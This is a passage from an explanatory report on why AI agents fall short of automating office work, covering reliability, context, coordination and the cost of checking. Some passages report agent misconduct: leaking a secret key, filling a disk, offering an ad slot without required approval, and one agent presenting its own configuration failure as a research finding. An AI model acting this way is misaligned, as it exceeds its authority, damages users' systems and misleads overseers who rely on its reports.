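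An agent that completes a task once may fail it on another attempt. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the original OSWorld tasks. An agent based on GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times.

On a typical run this agent solved about 58% of tasks. It nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. About 42% fell in between, meaning the agent could do them but not reliably. If every attempt at every task had the same 58% chance of success, the agent would have solved practically all the tasks at least once in ten attempts, and fewer than 1% of them in all ten.

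One possible cause is that language models usually choose their words partly by chance. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models, two became more reliable and one became less reliable. The researchers also made cosmetic changes to the computer's screen, which reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts from 61% to 56%.

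Unclear instructions were a bigger problem. The researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grading script would accept. The GPT-5 agent then solved 58% of them in all three runs, up from 45%, while Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61% to 67%. This suggests that some of the apparent unreliability came from the agent choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request. However, the researchers could use the grading script to write the clearer instructions. An ordinary office has no such script, and the person making the request may not have decided exactly what they want.

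Agents also varied in how they planned their work. The researchers had them use the successes and failures of earlier attempts to plan the next one. Two rounds of this raised the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent solved consistently from 58% to 65%, but did not help Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suspect that their method missed some of what Sonnet did, because Sonnet often worked through code instead of the screen.

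Better models could remove much of this variation. They could stick to a plan that works, cope with small changes on the screen and ask about ambiguous instructions, though somebody would still have to answer their questions.

### Trying the same task many times

When agents are cheap to run, another way to compensate for their unreliability is to run several copies at once on the same task and keep the best result. This works very well if someone can identify a correct result. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. If five copies try the task, the chance that they all fail is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, so at least one succeeds about 99.8% of the time. But if nobody can tell the good results from the bad and one is picked at random, the chance of getting a good one is still 70%.

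Voting helps when the task is a yes-or-no question, where the majority of five answers is right 84% of the time. For a task with many possible results, such as designing a spreadsheet, the copies may produce five different answers, leaving no majority.

Most checkers are neither perfect nor useless. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that the checker accepts a right result, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The proportion of accepted results that are right is then:

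pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p at 70%, a at 90% and b at 10%, about 95% of accepted results are right. Running more copies makes it more likely that the checker will accept something, but it does not raise that share. On a harder task, where p is 20%, only 69% of the results accepted by the same checker are right. Repeated attempts therefore help least on the hardest tasks, unless the checker also improves.

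Real attempts are not independent either. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues approximated a perfect checker by telling agents when they had failed and letting them try up to five more times. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, the GPT-5 agent would have ended above 99%, but it reached only about 65%. It reached 73% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong, so knowing what the user wanted helped these agents more than another try did.

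### Separate tasks and shared tasks

Running many copies of an agent is most useful when each has its own task. This increases the amount of work done but does not speed up any one task, and it also multiplies the failures. If agents fully complete 32% of their tasks, a thousand agents with one task each would finish 320 and leave 680 unfinished, and somebody would have to sort the finished tasks from the rest.

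Sharing one task among many agents is harder because the parts depend on each other. In the expenses claim, one agent could collect the receipts while another studied the rules, but neither could complete the form alone. If an email changed the claim, every affected agent would need the update. The number of pairs of agents that could disagree rises from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with a hundred.

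One solution is to have the agents report to a coordinator, but the coordinator can then become the bottleneck. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, which agents can divide equally, and the coordinator spends six minutes on each agent's report. With ten agents, the work takes ten hours and the reports take one, for a total of 11 hours. With a hundred agents, the work takes one hour and the reports take ten, again totaling 11 hours. The project finishes fastest with about 32 agents, in just over six hours. Faster coordinators or layers of coordinators would help, but adding agents eventually slows the project down.

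Coordination between agents is closely related to memory within one agent. Dong and colleagues classified the mistakes of single agents by adapting MAST, a list of ways in which groups of agents fail. They reinterpreted communication breakdowns between agents as a single agent's failure to carry information from one step to the next. Dividing a long task among several agents can leave each with less to remember but more to tell the others. Better models should be good at both remembering and communicating, if the information exists somewhere they can read it.

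### How agents overloaded Anthropic's source control

Software companies coordinate their programmers through source control, a system that stores code, records every change and combines the work of different people. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agents produced so many changes that the source-control system could not keep up.

Anthropic's engineers report that the company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). The larger number looks like a peak. According to Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the company's chart shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May average.

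By then, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to source control, automated testing, and the systems that turn code into working programs. Engineers had designed this infrastructure for the pace of human programmers.

Like most of the software industry, Anthropic used a source-control system called Git, which gives each user a complete copy of the code and its history so that people can work offline. At Anthropic, a compressed working copy had grown to more than 25 gigabytes, and automated tests alone needed the code about 25 million times a day. Sending a full copy each time would have moved over 600 million gigabytes a day. The engineers coped for a while by running duplicate Git servers, several hundred at the peak (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic's Scion*).

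They then replaced Git with their own system, called Scion. Agents are always online, so Scion does not need to give each of them a complete copy. With Claude's help, seven people took five months to build Scion, a code-review tool and several related systems, and to move the company's code across. Newman compares this with a similar but more difficult project at Google, which took a larger team over four years. Scion needs one two-hundredth of the computing resources that the duplicate servers did, and tests can get the code in seconds instead of minutes.

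Source control was therefore a weak link at Anthropic, but not a remaining limit, since the agents that overloaded it also helped to replace it. Replacing it was the kind of targeted effort that Dominic Coey said was missing from Jones and Tonetti's model. The work went quickly partly because Anthropic owned the whole process and did not need permission from a regulator or a customer.

The bottleneck then moves somewhere else. Anthropic reports that each time it removes a bottleneck, the amount of code immediately grows again. More code takes more chips to test and can create a queue for review. It also doesn't necessarily add more value. Ten times as many changes could include many small ones, or many that fix earlier changes, and merge counts include these along with useful new features.

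People were still part of the process. Anthropic makes heavy use of agents that look for flaws in other agents' work, a method Willison also uses in his own projects. The company found this very effective but sometimes short-sighted, and skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of Scion for hypothetical problems. The reviewing agents could find things that might go wrong, but they were worse at judging which ones mattered to Anthropic.

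### Which failures would remain

Better models should remove most mistakes in operating software. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place to click in complicated professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents struggle with moving pop-ups mainly because they are too slow, and they are getting faster. They are also likely to drop fewer instructions and miss fewer updates, as long as they can read them. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing track of old ones.

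Guessing is only partly a failure of the model. A better agent would notice missing information and ask for it. OpenAI says Astra does this when the answer could change the outcome, while continuing work that does not depend on the reply. But asking helps only if somebody knows the answer and has time to give it. If the missing information is a writer's taste, as in Epoch AI's trial, or what was in a customer's freezer, the limit is context.

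Reliable computer use would likewise prevent only some of the errors that come from skipped checks. An agent can learn to reread a form before submitting it, and this should catch many of the errors in the expenses task. OSWorld 2.0 defines a correct result for each task, with an average of 27 checkpoints that were tested on both people and agents. Nobody has done this for most office work, so verification would still be a problem. An agent could check everything it knew about and still deliver something the customer did not want.

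Some agents also caused damage while making progress on their tasks. One published a project's code along with a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a computer with 398 megabytes free and filled the disk. OpenAI's results suggest that better models will do this less. On its internal test of tasks selected to provoke harmful behaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, but even at one in ten thousand, a company running a million tasks a day would have 100 incidents a day, and someone would be liable for the damage.

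Physical constraints hardly appear in these results, because every OSWorld 2.0 task takes place on a computer. In one task, the agent has to reconstruct a support bracket from an engineering drawing. The agents tested produced plausible models of the bracket with the wrong geometry. Better AI should correct this, but a workshop would still have to make the bracket.

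## Context: what an agent can hold, remember and find out

Agents that missed a changed budget or guessed a missing figure lacked context when they needed it. People who build agents use the word "context" for five different problems.

Suppose an AI agent is deciding whether an insurer should pay for a roof damaged by hail. The policy, photographs and letters may be too long for its context window, the amount of text and other input a model can take into account at once. If the file does fit, the agent may still overlook an exclusion on page 340. It may have dealt with the same customer last month and remember nothing about her. It may have handled ten thousand roof claims and be no better at judging them than when it started. The decision may also depend on something only the local adjuster knows, such as a roofer's habit of inflating his invoices.

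The five problems are the size of the window, how well the agent uses a full window, memory between sessions, learning on the job, and information the agent cannot reach. Solving one may not help with the others. For example, a window ten times larger would hold the whole file, but it still wouldn't include the roofer's habit.

### Why long windows cost memory

Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google offered a window of a million tokens in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2025, and by early 2026 this was a common size for leading models. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

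Long windows need a lot of computer memory because of how the models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps the model find the token again when it is relevant, and the value holds what the token contributes. To choose its next word, the model compares what it is looking for with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and draws mostly on the values of those that match. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them instead of calculating them again for each new word. This store is the key-value cache:

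cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parts of a layer that make separate comparisons, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, its cache needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, though the model's own window was much shorter. Its 70 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million-token cache would be more than twice the size of the model.

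Copies of a model running on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache. The caches for a thousand agents with full context windows would take up 328 terabytes, the memory of about 4,100 Nvidia H100 chips. Agents are much cheaper to run when their contexts start with the same text, because the software can store that text once. If the first 900,000 tokens were the same for every agent, such as company manuals, the total would fall to about 33 terabytes.

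Engineers have found ways to shrink every factor in the formula except the number of tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the 64 heads that make comparisons share keys and values in groups of eight. Without this sharing, the cache for a million tokens would take up 2.6 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte halves the cache, and some models have layers that use only the last few thousand tokens. These savings can reduce accuracy somewhat. Chips are improving too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total capacity for running agents, measured by an index that counts computing, memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, nearly twice as much as computing capacity alone.

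Even so, a million tokens is small compared with what a person learns in a job. Someone who reads and hears 18,000 words a working day takes in about four million words a year, or more than five million tokens. At 0.33 megabytes per token, one year of that employee's experience would need 1.7 terabytes of cache. An office of a hundred people would produce over 500 million tokens a year, so an agent has to work with a selection of them.

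### Using a full window

A model can have a document in its context window and still fail to use it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle.

Newer models are much better at finding information in long conversations. In one test, a model has to reproduce the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a conversation of a million tokens. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18.5%.

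Most office work depends on finding and using several passages together, which is harder than finding one. An agent with an independent 76% chance of finding each of ten details would find all ten only 6% of the time. An agent handling a claim may also need to notice that a letter on page 12 changes the meaning of a clause on page 340, even though its instructions mention neither page.

### Carrying knowledge from one day to the next

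When a context window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction. The agent's software has a model summarise the work so far, then continues in a fresh window that starts with the summary. The process can repeat indefinitely, but each summary leaves things out, and the next one can draw only on what the last one kept of the earlier work.

Workloft's *Ship's Log* (2026), a small company's record of running its own agents, describes a test with 22 fixed rules. After one round of compaction, none of the rules survived word for word. The model could guess some of them, but it gave confident wrong answers for the rest. When the company kept the rules out of the summary and copied them unchanged into each new window, all 22 survived. This was one company testing its own system, but the result is plausible because a model can reconstruct a rule that every office has, such as checking the policy number,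 but not one particular to this office, such as never emailing customers in a certain village. Copying rules unchanged solves the problem for rules somebody has already marked as important, though it takes up some room in the window.

Retrieval leaves the documents outside the context window. Software searches the archive and brings in only the passages that seem relevant, so an agent can work with far more text than it could hold. But it misses anything the search does not match. An agent searching for hail damage will find the guidance on hail, but perhaps not a memo about a dispute with the roofer, and it has no obvious sign that anything is missing.

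An agent can also write notes for later sessions. Notes take few resources to write and store, people can read and correct them, and a thousand copies of the agent can share them. But the agent has to decide what to write down before anyone knows what will matter. Notes also go out of date. If a manager raises the approval limit from $5,000 to $8,000 and nobody updates the note, every copy that reads it will apply the old limit.

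Notes may not be enough to make an agent better at its job, just as a book about tennis doesn't make the reader a good player. Continual learning, which changes the model's weights in response to experience, could capture skills that are hard to put into words, but new training can damage old abilities. A wrong lesson is also hard to find and remove, because nobody can read the weights as they would a notebook. And a model that has learned from one client's files might reveal their contents while working for another.

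Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises interviews on what stops AI from automating most mental work. AISI spoke mainly to experts who think scaling up language models will be enough, but some of them thought AI could not match people across most such work without continual learning. AISI also lists larger context windows and better use of them as ways for AI to learn on the job. It suggests watching whether models that adapt their own weights move from laboratory demonstrations into real use.

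All forms of learning on the job need feedback. A claims office might process 100,000 claims a day and audit 50 of them. Its agents would get reliable feedback on those 50, plus whatever they could infer from complaints. Customers complain when an insurer pays them too little, but few complain about being paid too much, so agents that learned from complaints alone would gradually become too generous.

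### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

All of these methods assume that the information exists somewhere in a form the agent can read. A good deal of what people know at work does not. In a claims office, this unrecorded context might include:

- a habit, such as telephoning elderly customers instead of emailing them
- an exception, such as waiving a fee for a street that has flooded twice
- the reason for a past decision, such as paying a doubtful claim to end a long complaint
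- somebody's intentions, such as a homeowner's plan to sell the house instead of repairing it

A record of a past decision can be particularly misleading when it leaves out the reason. If a file shows that an insurer paid a doubtful claim but not why, an agent may treat the payment as a precedent and pay hundreds more like it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about this kind of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. Hayek thought a committee of experts might be able to assemble scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. No planning office could collect such facts in time, because they are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. Statistics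 leave out the local differences that matter. Hayek's solution was to let people on the spot decide, using prices to learn what they needed to know about the rest of the economy.

Hayek was objecting to decisions made by a distant centre, which is not an argument against AI automation. An insurer could bring AI closer to local knowledge by giving each branch its own agent to listen to meetings and read local messages. But the agent would learn only what people said near a microphone or typed into a computer, so it might never hear about Hayek's half-empty ship.

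The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. Hayek's shipper could write down which ships have space if asked, but an experienced adjuster who feels that a claim is wrong may be unable to say why.

Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge was recognising faces. Computers now do this very well because engineers gave them millions of labelled photographs instead of a list of rules. AI can therefore learn tacit knowledge from examples if there are enough of them and someone has marked which are right. This works less well for the adjuster's suspicions, because she may see only a few strange claims a year and the insurer may never find out whether she was right about them.

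### Permission, confidences and waiting

Giving an agent access to restricted files solves only part of the problem, because an agent that can read all of a company's mail must also determine what it may share and with whom.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. Other AI models played the agents' colleagues, who had their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks were technically easy. In one, the agent is programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. An advertiser needs a new slot, but the sales manager has to approve it in writing before anyone offers it. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly on one of three attempts. On the other two it offered the slot without approval, and once it then tried to withdraw the offer.

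The agent could have learned about the approval from the advertiser's contract in its files. The researchers required that the agent be able to find out every expectation in the benchmark. On average, the eleven models passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult, 69.7% of those where the difficulty came from other people, and 61.3% of those that required discretion and fairness. So agents often had access to the context they needed and still acted wrongly. The scores somewhat understate how well agents would do in an average office, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed.

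Better models may not fix all of this. Across eleven models, a broad index of AI capability correlated at 0.30 with how well they kept confidences and at 0.87 with their performance on the other checks. These figures suggest that capability accounts for about three quarters of the differences between models on the other checks, but only 9% of the differences in keeping confidences. With so few models, the lower figure is imprecise. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

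People are not especially discreet either. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion. Companies already employ people who sometimes say too much, so an employer considering an agent may care less about whether it is discreet than about whether a thousand copies would all be indiscreet in the same way.

Waiting for an answer is a simpler problem. If a claim raises three questions, the person who can answer them might take four hours to reply to each. The agent then waits 12 hours if each question depends on the previous answer, or four if it can ask all three at once. Good planning can save eight hours, but the agent can't reduce the wait below four.

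Agents can also ask more questions than people can answer. Suppose a storm brings in 10,000 claims, and each raises one question that takes a specialist two minutes to answer. Answering them all would take her about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour days. If 80% of the questions repeat earlier ones, and the agents share the answers they have already received, she only has to answer the 2,000 new questions, which would take about 67 hours.

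### Whole workdays

Newer benchmarks test whether an agent can hold information, use it and get it from colleagues, all within the same task. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments, and some parts of the project can only be done by its colleagues. New events keep arriving, so the agent has to change its priorities while keeping track of what it has already promised. It solves a workday only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

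Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays, or 39 of the 56. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The models all faced the same days, and Wong used expert review and checks to make sure each day was solvable, so most of the difference between 20% and 70% must come from the models rather than from missing information.

The result is weaker evidence about unrecorded context in real companies. As Barres and colleagues point out, the coworkers in ORGWorld speak lines that the benchmark's creators wrote. A benchmark needs a known right answer, so its creators have to write down everything the answer depends on. A real coworker may not know the answer, may give the wrong one, or may have a reason to withhold it.

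### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested agents on real work that its employees do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

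In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced work that met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every submission if a person had made it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

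Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. These included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Hong and colleagues do not estimate how much of the October shortfall came from missing context, but the failures they describe seem to have come mostly from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The agent did not need information from anyone at Epoch to avoid this, because it had chosen the limit itself and could see the empty results.

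The result of a graphic design task is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one. The model may have been bad at learning from examples, and the designer may also have known things the examples did not show, such as which drafts Epoch had turned down and why. A new employee would probably have asked a colleague, but the test did not allow the model any help.

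The business professor Ethan Mollick sometimes had similar trouble telling whether a fault came from the model's taste, a weakness in its abilities or his own vague request. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a children's game with bells. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but had not detected any of them on its own.

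### How much comes from missing context

The best way to separate missing context from weak ability is to supply the context and see what changes. Xuan (2026) did this for programming in *SWE-CoWork*. Agents received 101 assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knew only part of what the software had to do. An agent started with a brief description and had to find the rest by asking colleagues and reading records. Hidden tests then checked the result.

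The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that the new code was meant to satisfy, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before.

Both results can be true because errors compound here too. An agent that has a 79% chance of meeting each of twenty independent requirements meets them all less than 1% of the time. Missing context explained a large part of the errors, but the remaining errors still caused nearly every assignment that had failed before to fail again. By the same logic, once models make few errors of their own, missing context will much more often determine whether a task succeeds.

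Agents were also better at knowing whom to ask than at getting the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often failed to ask again. This failure should become less common, because a better agent would keep a list of unanswered questions.

These percentages don't apply directly to Epoch's tasks, which had no complete list of requirements to give the agents. But both sets of results indicate that most current failures would still happen if the agents had all the information they lacked.

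### If firms recorded everything

An optimist might reply that missing context is a temporary problem. New employees also arrive without knowing a firm's habits and exceptions, and they learn them. Firms could record every meeting, call and screen, and agents could study the recordings.

The argument gets stronger when many agents share what they learn. If training a claims handler takes 200 hours of her colleagues' time, training a thousand handlers takes 200,000 hours, while training one agent and copying its notes to the rest takes 200. Agents also don't leave for another job and take what they know with them. As they do more of the work, more of it is recorded, because their messages and actions are already on a computer. Unwritten office habits would matter less in an office with few people.

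There is also some evidence that agents are getting better at taking feedback. In Epoch AI's trial in February 2026, the writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and the writer decided it would be easier to start again. In November, Fable 5.2 incorporated Mollick's corrections within minutes. The tasks were different, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it is what one would expect if agents were becoming more like good trainees.

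The reply is weaker in other respects. Recording shows what people did, but often not why. An agent can watch a manager approve a hundred doubtful claims without learning what would have made her refuse one. Someone could ask her to explain each decision, but her time is limited and, as Polanyi argued, people cannot always explain what they know. People may also speak less openly when they know that a machine is recording them, and have their most sensitive discussions elsewhere. Privacy law and promises of confidentiality prevent some recording.

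Much of what a firm needs to know is outside the firm. An insurer can record its own staff, but not a customer's kitchen on the night of a storm or a roofer's conversations with his suppliers. The customer and the roofer may also have reasons to hide the truth. A new employee faces the same barriers, so an AI agent that learned as well as a new employee would still face them.

As AI takes over more of his tasks, the writer at Epoch AI expects to spend more time on fuzzy problems and on things that are hard to put into an AI's context. He expects AI to take over even that work eventually.

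### Which of the five would remain

The size of the context window would probably not remain a separate limit. The test for a remaining limit assumes that copies of an agent are cheap, and an agent with a long window is cheap only if the memory for its cache is cheap too. If memory chips stay scarce, that scarcity counts as a physical constraint.

Using a full context window well is a model ability, and it has improved quickly. Agents that fail ORGWorld's workdays have the same information as agents that solve them. This limit can reasonably be expected to disappear, although very long tasks may keep exposing small weaknesses for some time.

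An agent's memory between sessions will always lose something, because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. But people forget too, and an agent can keep the original documents and search them again. An agent's memory would limit automation only if it were worse than an employee's, and for written material it should soon be better.

Learning on the job is the least certain of the five. It is nearly solved if good notes and long context windows are enough. But some of the researchers AISI interviewed believe that expert judgement requires changing the model's weights, in which case automating the hardest work may have to wait for a safe way to do that. Research could find one, but the supply of feedback is harder to increase, because an agent that learns from audited claims can learn only as fast as somebody audits them.

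Some information would still be out of an agent's reach, though less than it first appears. People can decide to open locked files, and many office habits will be recorded as agents do more of the work. But some tasks would be delayed because a fact is expensive to observe, someone is entitled to keep a confidence, only one busy person can give the answer, or nobody has settled the question yet. An agent can ask a homeowner whether she plans to repair the roof or sell the house, but if she hasn't decided, the claim has to wait.

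## Why checking work costs effort even when errors are rare

An agent with all the information it needs can still make a mistake, and often nobody knows until someone checks. Checking takes about as long whether or not there is a mistake to find. A better agent makes fewer errors on insurance claims, for example, but each claim still takes as long to read. Better agents reduce the time spent checking only when errors become so rare that some claims are no longer worth reading.

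### What a check can establish

Suppose an AI agent calculates that an insurer owes $6,200 for a damaged roof. The insurer might want to know whether the figure is correct, whether it is what the company wanted, and whether the agent can handle the next roof claim without supervision.

A checker can tell whether the figure is correct by comparing it with something outside the agent's work, such as the policy, a price list or the roof itself. Software can do much of this if somebody has written down what counts as correct.

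A correct figure may still not be what the insurer wanted. The insurer may have preferred to send its own roofer, or to pay a little extra because it had kept this customer waiting for two months. Repeating the calculation would not reveal this. Someone who knows what the insurer wants, or has the authority to decide, has to look at the result.

Studying one roof closely can't show whether the agent will get the next one right, because one correct figure could be luck and one wrong figure could be a rare mistake by an excellent system. Judging that takes a record of many similar cases and a count of the failures. That record determines how closely anyone needs to check each new payment.

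### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when the average loss it prevents is greater than what it costs:

error probability × loss × detection rate > cost of the check

Suppose an error costs $10,000, and a $50 check catches 80% of errors. If 1% of claims contain an error, each check prevents an average loss of $80, which is more than it costs. If only 0.1% do, each check prevents an average loss of $8, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 0.625%.

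The table shows the average loss that one such check prevents.

| Error rate | $10,000 loss | $1 million loss | $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80 | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $800 | $80,000 |
| 0.001% | $0.08 | $8 | $800 |

When losses are bounded, greater reliability reduces the need for checking. An office with 10,000 claims and a 0.1% error rate can expect ten errors, costing $100,000 in total. Checking every claim would cost $500,000 and still miss two of the ten errors.

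If all claims carry the same risk, every one is worth checking at an error rate of 0.63% and none is at 0.62%, so a slightly more accurate AI could leave a review department with no claims worth checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similarly abrupt changes in a more general model, which also accounts for redoing the work when a check finds an error. There, a small difference in the AI's ability can shift a worker's best choice from using the AI with checks to using it without them.

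In practice, the change is more gradual because some claims are riskier than others. Suppose 10,000 claims have an average error rate of 0.1%, but software can pick out 500 with an error rate of 1.5%. Checking those 500 costs $25,000 and prevents about $60,000 in losses. Checking the other 9,500 would cost $475,000 and prevent about $20,000.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be when every agent is a copy of the same model. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each day that a software update makes all the agents misread the same clause and get all 1,000 of that day's claims wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1%, at which checking a single claim cost more than it saved. The expected loss is $10,000 a day, but five checks costing $250 would almost certainly expose the fault before the payments went out. When errors are correlated in this way,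 the first few checks are very valuable and further checks add almost nothing.

### How many successes it takes to trust a system

An office has to know the error rate to use the rule, and it can learn the rate only by checking work. When errors are rare, it has to check many cases to estimate the rate.

If each case fails with probability p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So a run of n cases without a failure is evidence, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 cases means checking about 300,000 cases in a row without finding a failure. At 12 minutes per check, that is 60,000 hours of work, or about 30 years for one full-time reviewer.

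The agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. A single failure raises the number of cases required to about 474,000.

Most offices don't need a standard this strict. To justify dropping the $50 checks on $10,000 claims, an insurer only has to show that the error rate is below 0.625%. That requires 480 cases with no errors found if the checks catch every error, or 600 if they miss one in five. The 600 checks cost $30,000, which a large office would soon recover.

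If an error would cost $10 million, the same calculation requires 600,000 clean cases, which would cost $30 million to check. In both examples, the evidence costs about three times the possible loss. A cheaper check would not change that ratio, because checking would remain worthwhile at lower error rates, and it would take more cases to show that the agent's error rate was low enough to stop. A company that makes a $10 million decision twice a year will never collect enough evidence this way to stop checking.

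The trials are easy to run because copies of an agent can work in parallel. A thousand copies could work through 300,000 old claims in a day, and software could mark their answers if the insurer already knew the right ones. The supply of old claims with reliable answers would limit the trials.

The result would also go out of date, because it applies to one version of the agent doing one kind of work. A new model or a new type of policy can change the error rate, and so can the customers. If dishonest roofers discover an invoice trick that the agent always misses, they will use it more often.

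### How a review queue behaves

Checks take time as well as money, and finished work has to wait for them. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The formula assumes that one reviewer checks items in the order they arrive, and that arrival times and review times both vary at random. The table assumes the reviewer can check 40 items in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

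| Items arriving per day | Share of the day the reviewer is busy | Mean time to finish an item |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 0.1 days (48 minutes) |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 day (8 working hours) |
| 41 | 100% | no stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

Raising arrivals by 30%, from 30 to 39 a day, makes the average item take ten times as long. With 41 arrivals a day, the reviewer falls behind by about one item a day, and after 250 working days the backlog averages at least 250 items, which is more than six days' work. Agents could make delays longer than the formula predicts, because a thousand of them may finish at about the same time.

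The error rate doesn't directly affect the length of the queue, because a reviewer who has to approve every item in it spends 12 minutes on each one, even if it is correct. Better agents therefore shorten the queue only if the office decides to review less. If agents produce 400 items a day and the office reviews 9% of them, 36 items enter the queue and take an average of two hours to clear. If it reviews 10%, the 40 items fill the reviewer's whole day, and the queue grows without limit.

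### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI improves, the main limit on economic growth will be people's capacity to check its work and take responsibility for it. Their central worry is that work will pile up faster than anyone can review it.

Their model gives each task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on the people doing the checking:

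cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time between doing a piece of work and learning whether it succeeded. It ranges from milliseconds for a program that won't compile to years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the effort of checking because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and they can afford to check the work when checking is within their budget for it. These two conditions sort all tasks into four zones, which the table shows with invented numbers for an economy of 100 tasks.

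| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 35 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 25 tasks |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 15 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 25 tasks |

Agents can cheaply do 60 of these tasks, and people can affordably check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 10% of all tasks, the measurability gap. They point out that the gap can understate the danger because it subtracts the tasks that people can check but agents can't yet do from those in the runaway risk zone. In this example, the zone contains 25 tasks, but the gap is only 10.

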